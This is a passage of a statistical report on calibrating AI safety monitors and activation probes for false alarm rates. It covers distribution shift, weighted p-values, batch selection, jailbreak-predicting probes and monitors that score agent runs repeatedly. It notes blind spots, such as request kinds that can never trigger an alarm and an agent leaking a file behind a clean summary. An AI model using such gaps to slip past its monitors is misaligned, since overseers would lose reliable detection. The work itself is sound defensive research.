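|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 2% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 11 |
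| 0.01% | 1.01% | 101 |

At α = 0.1% and ε = 1%, the bound allows 11,000 false alarms per million harmless requests instead of 1,000. A better proof could not lower the bound much, because the example with the earlier filter almost reaches it. The missing 1% of negatives in that example make ε exactly 1%, and the FPR is 1.099%, compared with the bound of 1.1%.

To keep the bound within twice a target of 0.1%, the operator would have to know that ε is at most 0.1%. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls it impractical to estimate the total variation distance without knowing the two probability densities. Only scores affect the alarms, so the operator can compare scores rather than whole requests, which is easier. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two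 cumulative distribution functions, which is often much smaller. In one of its examples, the total variation bound is too loose to guarantee 90% coverage at any α, while the new bound guarantees it asymptotically.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is still hard to measure precisely enough. With the DKWM inequality, estimating the distribution of live scores to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million live negatives. An operator with 2,995 independent live negatives could instead recalibrate on them and certify an FPR of 0.1% with the same confidence. Monitoring the score distribution helps operators decide when to recalibrate, but as Bista and colleagues note, it cannot restore a guarantee that has failed.

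### Changes in proportion do less damage

Knowing what kind of change to expect allows a better bound. Suppose that no kind of harmless request is more than $r$ times as common in live traffic as among the calibration negatives. Then no event is more than $r$ times as likely for a live negative, and

$$\text{FPR} \le r\alpha.$$

If a topic grows from 1% to 2% of harmless traffic, then ε is 1% and $r$ is 2. At α = 0.1%, the additive bound allows an FPR of 1.1%, but the multiplicative bound allows only 0.2%. An operator who expects that no topic will more than double can calibrate at 0.05% to keep the FPR below 0.1%, which raises the minimum calibration set from 999 negatives to 1,999.

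The multiplicative bound gives no guarantee when deployment includes kinds of request missing from the calibration set, because $r$ is then infinite. For a very low α, including a few examples of every kind of harmless request in the calibration data may therefore matter more than getting the proportions exactly right.

### Bounds for gradual drift

The proof of α + ε assumes that all calibration negatives come from one distribution. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, drop this assumption. Let $Z$ be the whole sequence of calibration points followed by the new one, and let $Z^i$ be the same sequence with the new point and the $i$-th calibration point swapped. In terms of false alarms, their result is

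$$\text{FPR} \le \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z, Z^i),$$

where $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance. The bound holds for any dependence between the points, and it stays valid if one compares only the scores in the two sequences.

For independent points, each distance in the sum is at most $2\varepsilon_i - \varepsilon_i^2$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is the distance between the distribution of the $i$-th calibration point and that of the new one. If every $\varepsilon_i$ is 1%, the bound at α = 0.1% is about 2.1%, nearly twice the 1.1% from the simpler argument. The bound is more useful when the calibration set mixes old and recent data, because the operator can give recent points more weight. Barber and colleagues suggest a weight of $\rho^{\,j}$ for a point that arrived $j$ steps before the new one, with $\rho$ slightly below 1. If the distribution moves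 by at most ε per step, the excess over α is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$. If it changed abruptly $k$ steps ago and has been stable since, the excess is at most $\rho^k$. If the data are exchangeable, the weights do not affect validity.

In a test on Australian electricity data with a target error rate of 10%, ordinary conformal prediction had an error rate of 14.8%, and weighting with $\rho$ = 0.99 reduced it to 11.0%. With the same weights, no alarm is possible at α = 0.1%, because the smallest possible p-value is $1-\rho$, or 1%. An alarm at 0.1% requires $\rho$ to be at least 0.999. After an abrupt change, the operator would then have to collect about 6,900 new negatives before the bound on the excess false positive rate fell to 0.1 percentage points. Discarding the old data and recalibrating on 999 new negatives would be quicker. Under gradual drift, the distribution can move by at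 most 5% over 100,000 negatives if the bound is to stay at 0.1 percentage points.

Barber and colleagues acknowledge that an additive bound can allow a substantial increase over the target error rate when that target is extremely low. They also give a multiplicative bound, but only for a particular model of contaminated data and for algorithms that treat the data points symmetrically.

### Weighted p-values

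If the operator knows how the distribution has changed, reweighting the calibration negatives can restore the original guarantee. The usual setting is covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not. Calibration negatives have distribution $P$ and live negatives have distribution $Q$. The weight $w(x)$ of an input is the ratio of its probability under $Q$ to its probability under $P$, so an input twice as common among live negatives as among calibration negatives has a weight of 2.

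The derivation starts with two harmless inputs, $a$ and $b$, one from the calibration set and one from live traffic. The probability that $b$ is the live one is proportional to $P(a)\,Q(b)$, and the probability that $a$ is the live one to $Q(a)\,P(b)$. Dividing both by $P(a)\,P(b)$ leaves $w(b)$ and $w(a)$. The same argument applies to $n+1$ inputs. Given their values but not their order, each is the live one with probability equal to its share of the total weight, instead of $1/(n+1)$. The p-value therefore counts weights rather than inputs:

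$$p = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\,S_i \ge s} w(X_i)}{w(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i)}.$$

This p-value is valid because the inputs among the $n+1$ that would get a p-value of at most α if they were the live one together hold at most a share α of the weight. The lowest-scoring of these inputs has a p-value at least as large as their combined share, and that p-value is at most α. The live input is one of them with probability equal to their share, so the FPR is at most α. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the corresponding result for prediction sets and note that the weights need to be known only up to a constant factor.

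Suppose 10,000 calibration negatives include 9,000 in English and 1,000 in Spanish, while live harmless traffic is half English and half Spanish. The weights are 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for English and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for Spanish. Suppose the ten highest calibration scores all come from Spanish requests. At α = 0.1%, the ordinary threshold is the tenth-highest score, which gives an FPR of about 1% on Spanish requests and 0.5% overall. With weights, a new Spanish request raises an alarm only if at most one calibration request scores at least as high. The FPR on Spanish requests is then about 0.2%, and the overall FPR falls to 0.1% if English requests almost never score that high.

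### Inputs that can never raise an alarm

An input that outscores the whole calibration set still has a p-value of

$$\frac{w(x)}{w(x) + \sum_{i} w(X_i)}.$$

If the calibration weights average 1, an input $x$ can raise an alarm only if $w(x)$ is at most about $\alpha n$. In the example, this limit is about 10 at α = 0.1%, so requests in both languages can raise alarms. At α = 0.01%, the limit is about 1, so no Spanish request can raise an alarm, however harmful it is.

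The detector therefore loses the ability to flag the kinds of traffic that have grown most since calibration. If a third language made up 0.1% of the calibration negatives but 2% of live ones, its weight would be 20 and its smallest p-value about 0.2%. At α = 0.1%, the detector would miss every harmful request in that language. The FPR would stay within its bound, so a check for false alarms would not reveal the problem. The operator would need about 20,000 calibration negatives, twice as many as before, for the detector to flag any request in this language.

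Large weights also make the rest of the calibration set less informative. A common measure of this loss, which Barber and colleagues use to choose the weights in one of their experiments, is the effective sample size, roughly

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w(X_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2}.$$

For the example with two languages, it is 3,600, little more than a third of the actual 10,000.

### Estimating the weights

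The operator usually has to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to distinguish live inputs from calibration inputs. For a probe, the natural input to this classifier is the several thousand activations, and small differences in each can combine to produce enormous weights. Suppose each of 4,096 activations follows an independent normal distribution whose mean has moved by 0.05 standard deviations. The exact weights then vary so widely that one effective calibration negative takes about 28,000 real ones. The total variation distance is 0.89, so the bound α + ε is useless too. Yet if the probe's weights are unrelated to the shift, its score typically moves by only about 0.05 standard deviations, which raises an FPR of 0.1% to at most 0.12%. Weighting on all the activations would therefore leave very few effective calibration negatives in order to correct an almost harmless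 change.

Estimated weights may also be wrong. Barber and colleagues stress that the covariate-shift method requires the likelihood ratio to be known exactly or well approximated, and that otherwise it has no guarantee even when the data have not shifted. Detectors are especially at risk when the operator compares unlabelled live traffic with a calibration set from which reviewers have removed the positives. The classifier that estimates the weights can then learn that harmful requests occur only in live traffic and give them large weights, which raises their p-values and suppresses the alarms they should cause. Comparing live traffic with the calibration pool before reviewers remove the positives avoids this bias.

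A safer approach is to weight on a few recorded categories, such as language, topic and length, as in the example above. The operator can estimate the frequency of each category accurately from a large sample, but the method then requires the scores of negatives within each category to have the same distribution in calibration and deployment. Weighting on the score itself would avoid this requirement, but the operator would have to know how common deployment negatives are at the highest scores, where they are rarest and most easily confused with positives.

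### BH on weighted p-values

The guarantee for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) doesn't extend to weighted p-values. Each p-value is still valid individually, but together they may lack the positive dependence that the proof for BH requires. Jin and Candès, who studied weighted p-values for conformal selection, left open whether BH still controls the false discovery rate (FDR) with them, although it did in all their experiments. Lim, in the preprint on weighted p-values introduced earlier, proves that the FDR can exceed the target. In one conformal selection problem with $n$ = 80 calibration points, $m$ = 8 test inputs and a target of $q$ = 10%, the FDR is 1.136$q$, or 11.36%. Lim verified the example in exact arithmetic, so the excess can't be a simulation error.

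The failure comes from a few kinds of input with very large weights. In the counterexample, the largest weight is 137 times the smallest. The number of high-weight inputs in the calibration set varies by chance, and when it is low, negatives can get p-values that are too small. This shortage can also lower the p-values of several positives enough for BH to reject them, which raises the cutoff for the whole batch. The cutoff is then highest when negatives are most likely to fall below it, which pushes the FDR above $q$.

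Lim also bounds how large the excess can be. Let $B$ be the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, and let $x = Bm/(nq)$ and $\kappa = B/n$. If $B$ is at most $n$, then

$$\frac{\text{FDR}}{q} - 1 \;\le\; \kappa + 1.612\sqrt{(1+\kappa)\,x} + 2.7726\left(2 + \frac{(1+\kappa)q}{3}\right)x.$$

When $x$ is small, the bound on this relative excess is of order $\sqrt{Bm/(nq)}$. In a limiting model, Lim constructs selection problems whose excess grows at this rate, but with a constant of about 0.054 at $q$ = 10%, compared with 1.612 in the bound.

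Suppose a batch has 1,000 requests, $q$ is 10%, and the calibration set is the 10,000 English and Spanish negatives from above. The weight ratio $B$ is 9, so $x$ is also 9, and the formula's upper bound on the FDR exceeds 100% and is uninformative. According to Lim, guaranteeing an excess of at most 30%, or an FDR of at most 13%, takes about 380,000$B$ calibration points for a batch this size, which is 3.4 million here. Lim's numerical searches suggest a much smaller risk. Across 909 optimised configurations, the excess stayed below $0.17\sqrt{x}$ whenever $B/n$ was at most 0.1. If the same held here, the FDR would be at most about 15%.

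The danger may be even smaller for a detector calibrated on negatives, because Lim's largest effects occur in selection problems. For outlier detection, the limiting model gives no excess of order $\sqrt{B/n}$ when $B/n$ is small enough, although some excess appeared in numerical searches at moderate values of $B/n$.

An operator who wants a guarantee can use weighted conformalized selection, which Jin and Candès developed for this problem. For each input, the method calculates a separate cutoff by running BH on the rest of the batch, with that input counted among the calibration points. It keeps the inputs whose p-values are below their cutoffs, then removes some so that the remaining number is consistent with the cutoffs. Lim recommends it for selection problems in which many inputs share a threshold, because it controls the FDR exactly in finite samples.

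Another option is to run ordinary BH at a lower level. Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction for arbitrary dependence, which divides $q$ by about 7.5 for a batch of 1,000, preserves the guarantee. But a Spanish request that outscores the whole calibration set could then raise an alarm only if the batch produced at least 38 alarms, instead of five. Lim's formula also gives a lower level with a proof if $x$ is small enough, but in this example no level qualifies. The rule of thumb from the numerical searches gives a level of about 6%, but without a guarantee.

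### A separate threshold for each group

Calibrating each group separately requires no weights. The operator divides inputs into groups, such as languages, using a rule fixed in advance, and compares each new input only with the calibration negatives in its own group. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the usual ranking argument within each group to prove that the guarantee holds there. The FPR is therefore at most α in every group, and also overall, however the mix of groups changes.

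In the example with two languages, the Spanish threshold at α = 0.1% is the highest of the 1,000 Spanish scores and the English threshold is the ninth-highest of the 9,000 English scores, so each language has an FPR of about 0.1%. The weighted method also kept the overall FPR at 0.1%, but its FPR was 0.2% on Spanish requests and almost zero on English ones. If Spanish later grew to 90% of harmless traffic, the old weights would give an overall FPR of about 0.18%, while the separate thresholds would need no change.

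When each group has its own threshold, the minimum sample size applies to every group. At α = 0.1%, 20 languages need 19,980 negatives for the average guarantee, or 59,900 for a guarantee that holds with 95% confidence in each language. For 95% confidence that all 20 thresholds meet the target, the operator can divide the 5% risk equally among them, which raises the total to about 120,000. If a language accounts for one harmless request in 1,000, finding 999 examples by random sampling takes about a million requests. Sampling by language leaves fewer requests for people to review, since software can identify the language first.

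Angelopoulos and colleagues make the same comparison for groups defined by label. Calibrating each category separately preserves the guarantees under any change in the mix, but produces very large prediction sets unless every category has many examples. Weighting for one known change can be more informative. Weighting suits an operator who knows how the mix has changed but has little data for some groups, while separate thresholds suit one who has enough data for each group but can't predict the mix. Neither method helps if the negatives within a group change, as when Spanish speakers start asking about a new topic. Finer groups reduce this risk but multiply the amount of data needed, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that no method can, in general, extend the guarantee to every individual input.

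## Experiments in which calibration and test data come from the same pool

The simplest way to test a conformal threshold is to shuffle one pool of labelled data, calibrate on one part and count false positives on another. Shuffling makes the calibration and test negatives exchangeable, which guarantees the bound on the false positive rate (FPR) for any data distribution. The experiment shows whether the code computes the threshold correctly and how many positives the detector catches at the required FPR. It can't show whether the bound will hold in deployment, because future traffic may not be exchangeable with the calibration data.

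### What a random split can test

If the observed FPR on a random split is far above the target, either the experimenter was unlucky or something is wrong with the procedure. The code may handle ties the wrong way round, or some calibration examples may also have been in the training set. To tell a mistake from bad luck, the experimenter needs to know how much the observed rate varies by chance. With $n$ calibration negatives, $N$ test negatives and no ties, its standard deviation over random splits is approximately

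$$\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{N}\right)}.$$

The smaller of the two sets contributes most of the variation, so enlarging the test set stops helping once it is much bigger than the calibration set. With 2,000 calibration negatives, 4,000 test negatives and α = 1%, the standard deviation of the observed FPR is 0.27 percentage points, so a correct implementation will usually give an observed FPR between 0.5% and 1.5%. At α = 0.1%, the standard deviation is 0.09 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the target, so a single split provides little information. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of this target would take about 200,000 negatives in each set.

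Leaving out the "+1" with 2,000 calibration negatives raises the average FPR from 1.00% to 1.05%. This increase is too small to detect with a single split, but a simulation can detect it. Without ties, the distribution of false alarms is the same for every detector, so the simulation can use random numbers between 0 and 1 as scores. The true FPR of each simulated threshold is known exactly, and the average over 10,000 simulated calibration sets is accurate to about 0.002 percentage points. The simulation needs no language model, but it can't show whether training examples have leaked into the real calibration set.

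No theorem predicts the true positive rate (TPR), so measuring it is the main reason to run the experiment on real data.

### A phishing filter with three scorers

Bista and colleagues drew their calibration and test data from the same pool of 39,935 emails from four public sources. They trained BERT on 26,202 of the emails to output a probability of phishing, and asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o to estimate the same probability from each email's subject and body. None of these detectors reads a language model's activations. They set the conformal thresholds on 2,000 legitimate emails at α = 1%. For comparison, they chose a second threshold on a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails, aiming for the same FPR. The test set had 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 positives.

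| Scorer | Distinct scores | FPR, validation threshold | TPR, validation threshold | FPR, conformal threshold | TPR, conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o, one random run | 33 | 3.6% | 87.2% | 0.5% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, mean of three random runs | 105 | 1.9% | 88.2% | 0.5% | 73.2% |

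All five conformal thresholds kept the observed FPR below 1%. The share of detections lost ranged from almost none to most.

For Claude, the reduction in false alarms may be worth the missed detections. Bista and colleagues describe a security team that handles 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. At the rates in the table, the conformal threshold would reduce false alarms from about 1,980 a day to about 400 and catch about 440 phishing emails instead of 470. The false share of alarms would fall from 81% to just under half. A team that loses more from 30 more missed phishing emails than from 1,580 unnecessary reviews would still prefer the looser threshold.

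For GPT-4o, the loss comes from ties, because it produced only ten distinct scores. Also flagging emails with the next lower score would have exceeded the 1% limit on the calibration emails, so the conformal rule stopped at a threshold with an observed FPR of 0.1%. Bista and colleagues conclude that a TPR of 56.4% is too low for deployment under a typical minimum requirement.

They then ran GPT-4o with some randomness in its answers and averaged three runs, which raised the number of distinct scores to 105 and the TPR to 73.2%. The larger number of distinct scores, which they credit for the improvement, can't fully explain it, because a single random run had 33 distinct scores instead of the deterministic version's ten, yet caught only half as many positives as that version. Averaging probably also helped by cancelling out noise in the individual answers, though it triples the number of calls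 to the model. An activation probe has less need for averaging because its scores rarely tie.

BERT is the closest of the three to a probe in this respect, and its two kinds of threshold performed almost identically. In a simulation with 2% phishing, the conformal threshold reduced false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails, and the share of alarms that were false from 29% to 22%. Bista and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 43 for the reduction of 25 false alarms. But the two rates correspond to roughly 33 and 23 false alarms among the 3,911 legitimate test emails, so the reduction depends on about ten emails.

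Much of the apparent reduction in false alarms is probably also due to chance. Both rules aim for an FPR of 1%, and without ties their average FPRs would differ by less than 0.1 percentage points. A new draw of 2,000 calibration emails would typically change the conformal FPR by about 0.2 percentage points, or 22 false alarms per 10,000 emails, which is nearly as large as the apparent reduction.

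The BERT result also suggests that a good scorer could meet a stronger guarantee with little loss in detection rate. With 2,000 negatives and α = 1%, the ordinary conformal threshold is the 20th-highest score. For 95% confidence that the true FPR is below 1%, the operator would have to use the 13th-highest score, and the FPR would average 0.65%. BERT detected 99.5% of positives at an observed FPR of 0.6%, so the stricter threshold would have barely reduced its detection rate.

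### Why the ordinary threshold did so badly on Claude

An FPR of 4.0% is too high to be due to sampling error alone. A threshold with an FPR of at most 1% on the validation set flags no more than 17 of the set's 1,705 legitimate emails. If the threshold's true FPR were 4.0%, it would flag about 68 on average, and the chance of it flagging 17 or fewer would be negligible. Sampling error alone also can't explain the 3.6% FPR in the single random run of GPT-4o.

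Ties are the likeliest cause. For temperature scaling and isotonic regression, Bista and colleagues put the threshold at the validation quantile that matches α. Suppose 0.5% of legitimate emails score above 0.9 and another 3.5% score exactly 0.9. The quantile for 1% is then 0.9, and a detector that raises an alarm at 0.9 or above has an FPR of 4%. If this is what happened, moving the threshold just above the tied score would have removed the overshoot without any conformal method. The conformal rule does this automatically, which is a practical advantage, but a smaller one than a fivefold reduction in false alarms suggests. (Another possibility is that the validation emails differed from the test emails, in which case the data didn't all come from one pool.)

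Bista and colleagues also report that conformal calibration missed the 1% target by 0.5 percentage points on average, compared with about 1.2 for the alternatives. This average counts an FPR below the target as an error just like one above it. All of the conformal misses were below the target, which is the safe direction. The largest, 0.9 percentage points for GPT-4o, explains why that detector was too weak to deploy.

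The TPRs may not carry over to a real mailbox either. Only 28.7% of the positives were phishing, and the rest were ordinary spam. A simple word-based classifier could also identify an email's source with 97.7% accuracy, so a detector trained on such data can score well partly by recognising which archive an email came from. As Bista and colleagues point out, this doesn't invalidate the comparison between thresholds, because all the methods used the same scores. But it makes it hard to judge how much a strict threshold would lower the TPR in practice, since positives that are easy to recognise stay above the threshold even when it rises. Their separate test with a change of source confirmed that meeting the target on a random split does not guarantee meeting it under an arbitrary shift.

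### Probes that predict what the model will do

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, applied a method based on conformal prediction to activations to find out whether a probe could predict what a language model would do before it wrote anything. Their probes read the activations of the prompt's last token at the 18th of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They got the labels by letting the model answer and checking what it did, so they didn't need to label examples by hand for behaviors such as answering in the wrong format.

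Ashok and May first used the probes to save computation. A model often gives better answers if it writes out its reasoning first, but that takes many tokens. If the probe can predict the model's answer beforehand, the system can return that prediction and skip the reasoning. On 27 text classification datasets, this reduced computation by 65% on average. Accuracy rose on some datasets and never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points. Ashok and May explain that when the probe mispredicts the model's answer, the model is also more likely to be wrong, so some of the probe's mistakes don't lower accuracy.

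They also used the probes as warning systems, in which a probe makes a prediction only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. The table gives the share of test inputs on which the probe made a prediction and how often those predictions matched what the model then did.

| Behavior predicted | Test data | Inputs with a prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing or answering malicious and harmless requests | WildJailbreak | over 83% | over 90% |
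| Answering or declining questions that may have no answer | SelfAware | over 44% | over 90% |
| The same | KnownUnknown | over 15% | over 90% |
| Following a required JSON format | three question-answering datasets | over 8% on two, none on the third | at least 84% |

The probes made predictions on only about 4% of inputs in the hardest task, which was to predict whether the model would be confident in its own answer.

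The published version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports that a warning system built on the probes reduced jailbreaking by 91%. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse.) A reduction of that size would take a success rate of 30% down to 2.7%. The figure doesn't measure how many harmless requests the system would block, and a system that blocked every request would reduce jailbreaking by 100%.

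### The error that these probes limit

To set the confidence threshold, Ashok and May look for the lowest value $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{\#\{i : c_i \ge t \text{ and prediction } i \text{ is correct}\}}{\#\{i : c_i \ge t\}} \ge 0.9,$$

where $c_i$ is the probe's confidence in its prediction for the $i$-th validation input. The rule limits the share of errors among confident predictions to 10%. The denominator contains predictions of both kinds, "will refuse" and "will answer", and leaves out every input on which the probe isn't confident. An FPR would have all the negatives in the denominator, and a false discovery proportion would have only the alarms.

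The difference can be large. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests would jailbreak the model. A probe is confident on 8,300 requests. It predicts "no jailbreak" for 7,700 of them, all correctly, and "jailbreak" for the other 600, of which 60 are correct. Its confident predictions are right 93% of the time, which satisfies the rule. But if all 600 "jailbreak" predictions raise alarms, the FPR is 540/9,900, or 5.5%, and nine out of ten alarms are false.

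If a probe makes confident predictions on 83% of inputs and is wrong on a tenth of those, it is confidently wrong on 8.3% of all inputs. In traffic that is almost entirely harmless, nearly all of these errors could be false alarms, so the rule alone doesn't prevent an FPR of around 8%. On a test set that is half harmless, the FPR could be as high as 16.6%.

The 10% limit also lacks a proof. Ashok and May cite the standard conformal theorem, which states that the prediction set contains the true label for at least a chosen share of inputs. An empty set contains no label, so an abstention counts as an error under the theorem. Their probe abstained on nearly 85% of inputs on KnownUnknown, so it can't have achieved the theorem's coverage at 90%. The rule in the formula controls a different quantity and doesn't account for the size of the validation set.

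Such an allowance would make the rule much stricter. With 100 confident predictions in the validation set, the rule accepts up to ten errors. To have 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 10%, an operator could accept only four, by the same binomial sum that gives thresholds for the FPR. Even the limit of four assumes a threshold fixed in advance, whereas the rule searches many thresholds for the lowest that qualifies, which favors thresholds that had few validation errors by chance. As written, the rule would also accept a threshold with only one prediction above it, if that prediction is correct.

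The result on the JSON task is consistent with this weakness. The share of correct predictions fell as low as 84%, which is an error rate 1.6 times the 10% limit. The excess errors could also be due to chance in the test data, since the probe made few predictions on this task. The probes met the 90% standard on the refusal tasks, so the rule is a reasonable heuristic for saving computation, where a mistake does little harm. An operator who needs a limit on false alarms should calibrate for one directly.

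### Calibrating the same probes for false alarms

The probes would need no change. The operator would define a negative as a request that the model handles acceptably, use the predicted probability of a jailbreak as the score, and compute conformal p-values from held-out negatives. At α = 0.1%, this requires at least 999 negatives, or 2,995 for 95% confidence. These numbers are feasible because Ashok and May allowed up to 50,000 examples per dataset for training and validation, and found that fewer than 1,000 training examples were often enough. Most of the labelled data could therefore be used for calibration.

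The labels describe the model's behavior, so an update to the model can change the labels as well as the activations. A request that the old model refused may jailbreak the new one. After an update, the operator would have to run the calibration requests through the new model and judge its answers again. Software can check whether an answer follows a required format, but someone has to decide whether a jailbroken model gave away anything harmful.

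Several findings in Ashok and May bear on how many positives such a detector would catch. Requiring more confidence made no difference up to a point. Beyond that point, predictions became more accurate, but the share of inputs with a prediction fell towards zero. A strict limit on false alarms could similarly leave only the clearest cases above the threshold. Predictions were less accurate when the model's answers were longer. Among Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, larger models gave better probes. The main results also held for a Mistral model and a DeepSeek model.

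Ashok and May's probes failed at one task, predicting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. They did little better than chance, probably because the model's activations don't indicate gaps in its knowledge. Even after calibration, such a probe would catch only about 1% of the wrong answers at α = 1%.

Calibration is also specific to the token the probe reads. On one dataset, Ashok and May trained probes on earlier tokens of the question. Probes on tokens in the first quarter made close to random predictions, but with slightly higher confidence than probes on later tokens. A confidence threshold chosen for the last token would therefore let through many unfounded predictions from earlier ones. Calibrating on negatives at the earlier position would limit the false alarms, but the probe would detect few positives.

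### Selecting outputs to trust

In the experiments above, a detector picks out suspicious inputs. *Conformal Alignment* (2024) instead picks out outputs that are good enough to use. The user chooses a criterion, such as whether an answer is correct, and the method selects from a batch of $m$ new outputs those predicted to meet it. Each selected output is a discovery, and it is a false discovery if it fails the criterion. The method is a form of conformal selection and keeps the false discovery rate (FDR) at or below a chosen level for any language model and any criterion. The guarantee doesn't require activations, though an activation probe could supply the predictions.

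This is easier than raising alarms about rare harms, because many outputs are usually good. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the operator wants at most 10% errors among those it releases. If the method selects 600 answers, at most 60 of them are wrong on average. The minimum calibration size for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) applies to selections as well as alarms. With $q$ = 10%, 16 labelled answers would be enough in principle to select 600 of the 1,000, while flagging a single attack in a batch of the same size would take 9,999 labelled examples.

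The advantage disappears if the criterion is the absence of a rare harm. Suppose one output in 10,000 is harmful. Releasing everything would already give a false share of 0.01%, so a target of 10% would be pointless. Reducing the false share tenfold, to 0.001%, while still releasing nearly all outputs would take about 100,000 labelled outputs, roughly as many as BH needs to raise alarms about harms this rare.

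The two tasks also lead to different mistakes when there is too little calibration data. A detector raises no alarms and lets every harmful input through, while a selection method selects nothing, so the system withholds every output or sends it to a person. The second failure is safer for an operator who can tolerate the delay, but a chatbot that has to answer millions of people at once could not work this way.

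### BH on a batch of probe scores

No published study appears to have run BH on a batch of inputs scored by an activation probe. Bates and colleagues applied BH to conformal p-values for handwritten digits and credit card transactions, counting each flagged outlier as a discovery, but they didn't use a language model's activations. Their experiments are still a useful model for such a study because they averaged over many calibration sets. The FDR is an average, so one batch with one calibration set can't confirm or refute a bound on it.

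On randomly split data, even a probe that outputs random numbers meets the FDR target, so a study of probes on such data would learn more from the share of positives that BH finds and how often it raises no alarms. Existing results for probes with a fixed threshold don't give these quantities for rare harms. With ten positives in a batch of 10,000 and a target FDR of 10%, BH can allow only about one false alarm, an FPR of 0.01%. The probe by McKenzie and colleagues caught 43% of high-stakes cases at an FPR of 1%, which is a hundred times higher.

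The study would need a pool of about 110,000 harmless requests. Of these, 9,990 would be the negatives in a batch of this kind, and 99,999 would be used for calibration, which is enough for BH to raise even a single alarm. The experimenter could reshuffle the pool for every repetition, but the results would then apply only to requests like those in the pool.

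## Monitors that score the same conversation many times

So far the detector has scored each input once. A probe on a chatbot or an agent usually scores a conversation many times, once per token, reply or task step, and an alarm on any of these scores interrupts the whole conversation. A threshold with a low false positive rate (FPR) per score can therefore have a much higher FPR per conversation.

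### How false alarms add up

Whatever one alarm is spent on, such as a request, a conversation or an agent's whole task, is the alarm unit. Suppose a monitor looks at a harmless unit $k$ times, and each look has probability $p$ of a false alarm. If the looks are independent, they all stay silent with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the unit's FPR is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

| FPR per look | 10 looks | 20 looks | 100 looks | 1,000 looks |
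|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 99.4% | about 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 63.4% | about 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Looks at the same conversation are rarely independent. Gao points out that without independence, $k$ looks with an FPR of $p$ each can give a conversation-level FPR anywhere from $p$ to $\min(1, kp)$. For ten looks at 5%, the range is 5% to 50%. The rate is lowest when the false alarms all fall in the same few conversations, for example because the probe reacts to the same odd opening message at every turn, and highest when no conversation has more than one false alarm. Testing the probe on more individual looks doesn't narrow the range, because the rate depends on how the scores within a conversation vary together.

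An operator could rely on the upper limit and calibrate each look at $\alpha/k$. This is valid under any dependence between looks, but it requires many calibration negatives. To keep the FPR at 0.1% per conversation over 100 looks, each look needs an FPR of 0.001%, and so at least 99,999 calibration negatives. If the scores are strongly correlated, the threshold will also be far stricter than necessary.

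### One maximum per conversation

A monitor raises an alarm during a conversation exactly when the highest score in it exceeds the threshold. The operator can therefore treat the conversation as a single input whose score is that maximum:

1. Collect $n$ harmless conversations that played no part in training.
2. Run the monitor on each one as in deployment, and record only its highest score.
3. Set the threshold from these $n$ maxima, using the ordinary conformal rule or the binomial sum for a calibration-conditional guarantee.
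4. In deployment, raise an alarm as soon as any score exceeds the threshold.

All the results for a single input now apply to whole conversations. Scores within a conversation can depend on each other in any way, but the conversations must be exchangeable, and the calibration-conditional guarantee also requires them to be independent. Calibrating to an FPR of 0.1% per conversation requires at least 999 harmless conversations, or 2,995 for 95% confidence, however many times the monitor scores each one.

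*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that search for documents and use software tools. It treats a whole run as one unit, so the steps within a run need not be independent. It also proves that controlling the risk visible in the final answer does not, without further assumptions, control the risk of the whole run. For example, an agent could send a private file to a stranger and still write a faultless summary, so the monitor has to score the steps where harm can occur.

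The operator has to choose the unit before calibrating. In one of four settings in an audit of activation monitors, Gao treats ten attempts at the same task as one unit, because a system may retry a failed task. A threshold calibrated on single attempts would allow more false alarms per task. Similarly, a threshold calibrated on conversations shorter than live ones would allow more false alarms per conversation. For conversations with no natural end, the operator can set a limit, such as 200 turns, after which a new unit begins.

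Using the same threshold at every step can reduce the probe's power. If harmless scores tend to rise towards the end of a task, the late steps determine the threshold, and an unusually high score at an early step may stay below it. The operator can correct for this by subtracting the typical harmless score at each step, estimated on separate data, before taking the maximum. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, prove that the calibration-conditional guarantee holds for any fixed function of the scores so far, which includes this correction.

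### Why many rows do not make many calibration points

Suppose an operator calibrates a monitor on the maximum score from each of 50 harmless 200-turn conversations. With only 50 maxima, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, so the monitor can't raise an alarm at α = 1%. Calibrating on all 10,000 individual scores would at best limit the FPR per turn, not per conversation.

It might not even do that reliably, because scores from one conversation, like those from one user, tend to be high or low together. If one of the 50 conversations is a computer security lesson, its turns could have the 200 highest scores. The threshold at α = 1% is the 100th-highest score, so that conversation would determine it. Another sample of 50 might include no such lesson, and the threshold would be much lower.

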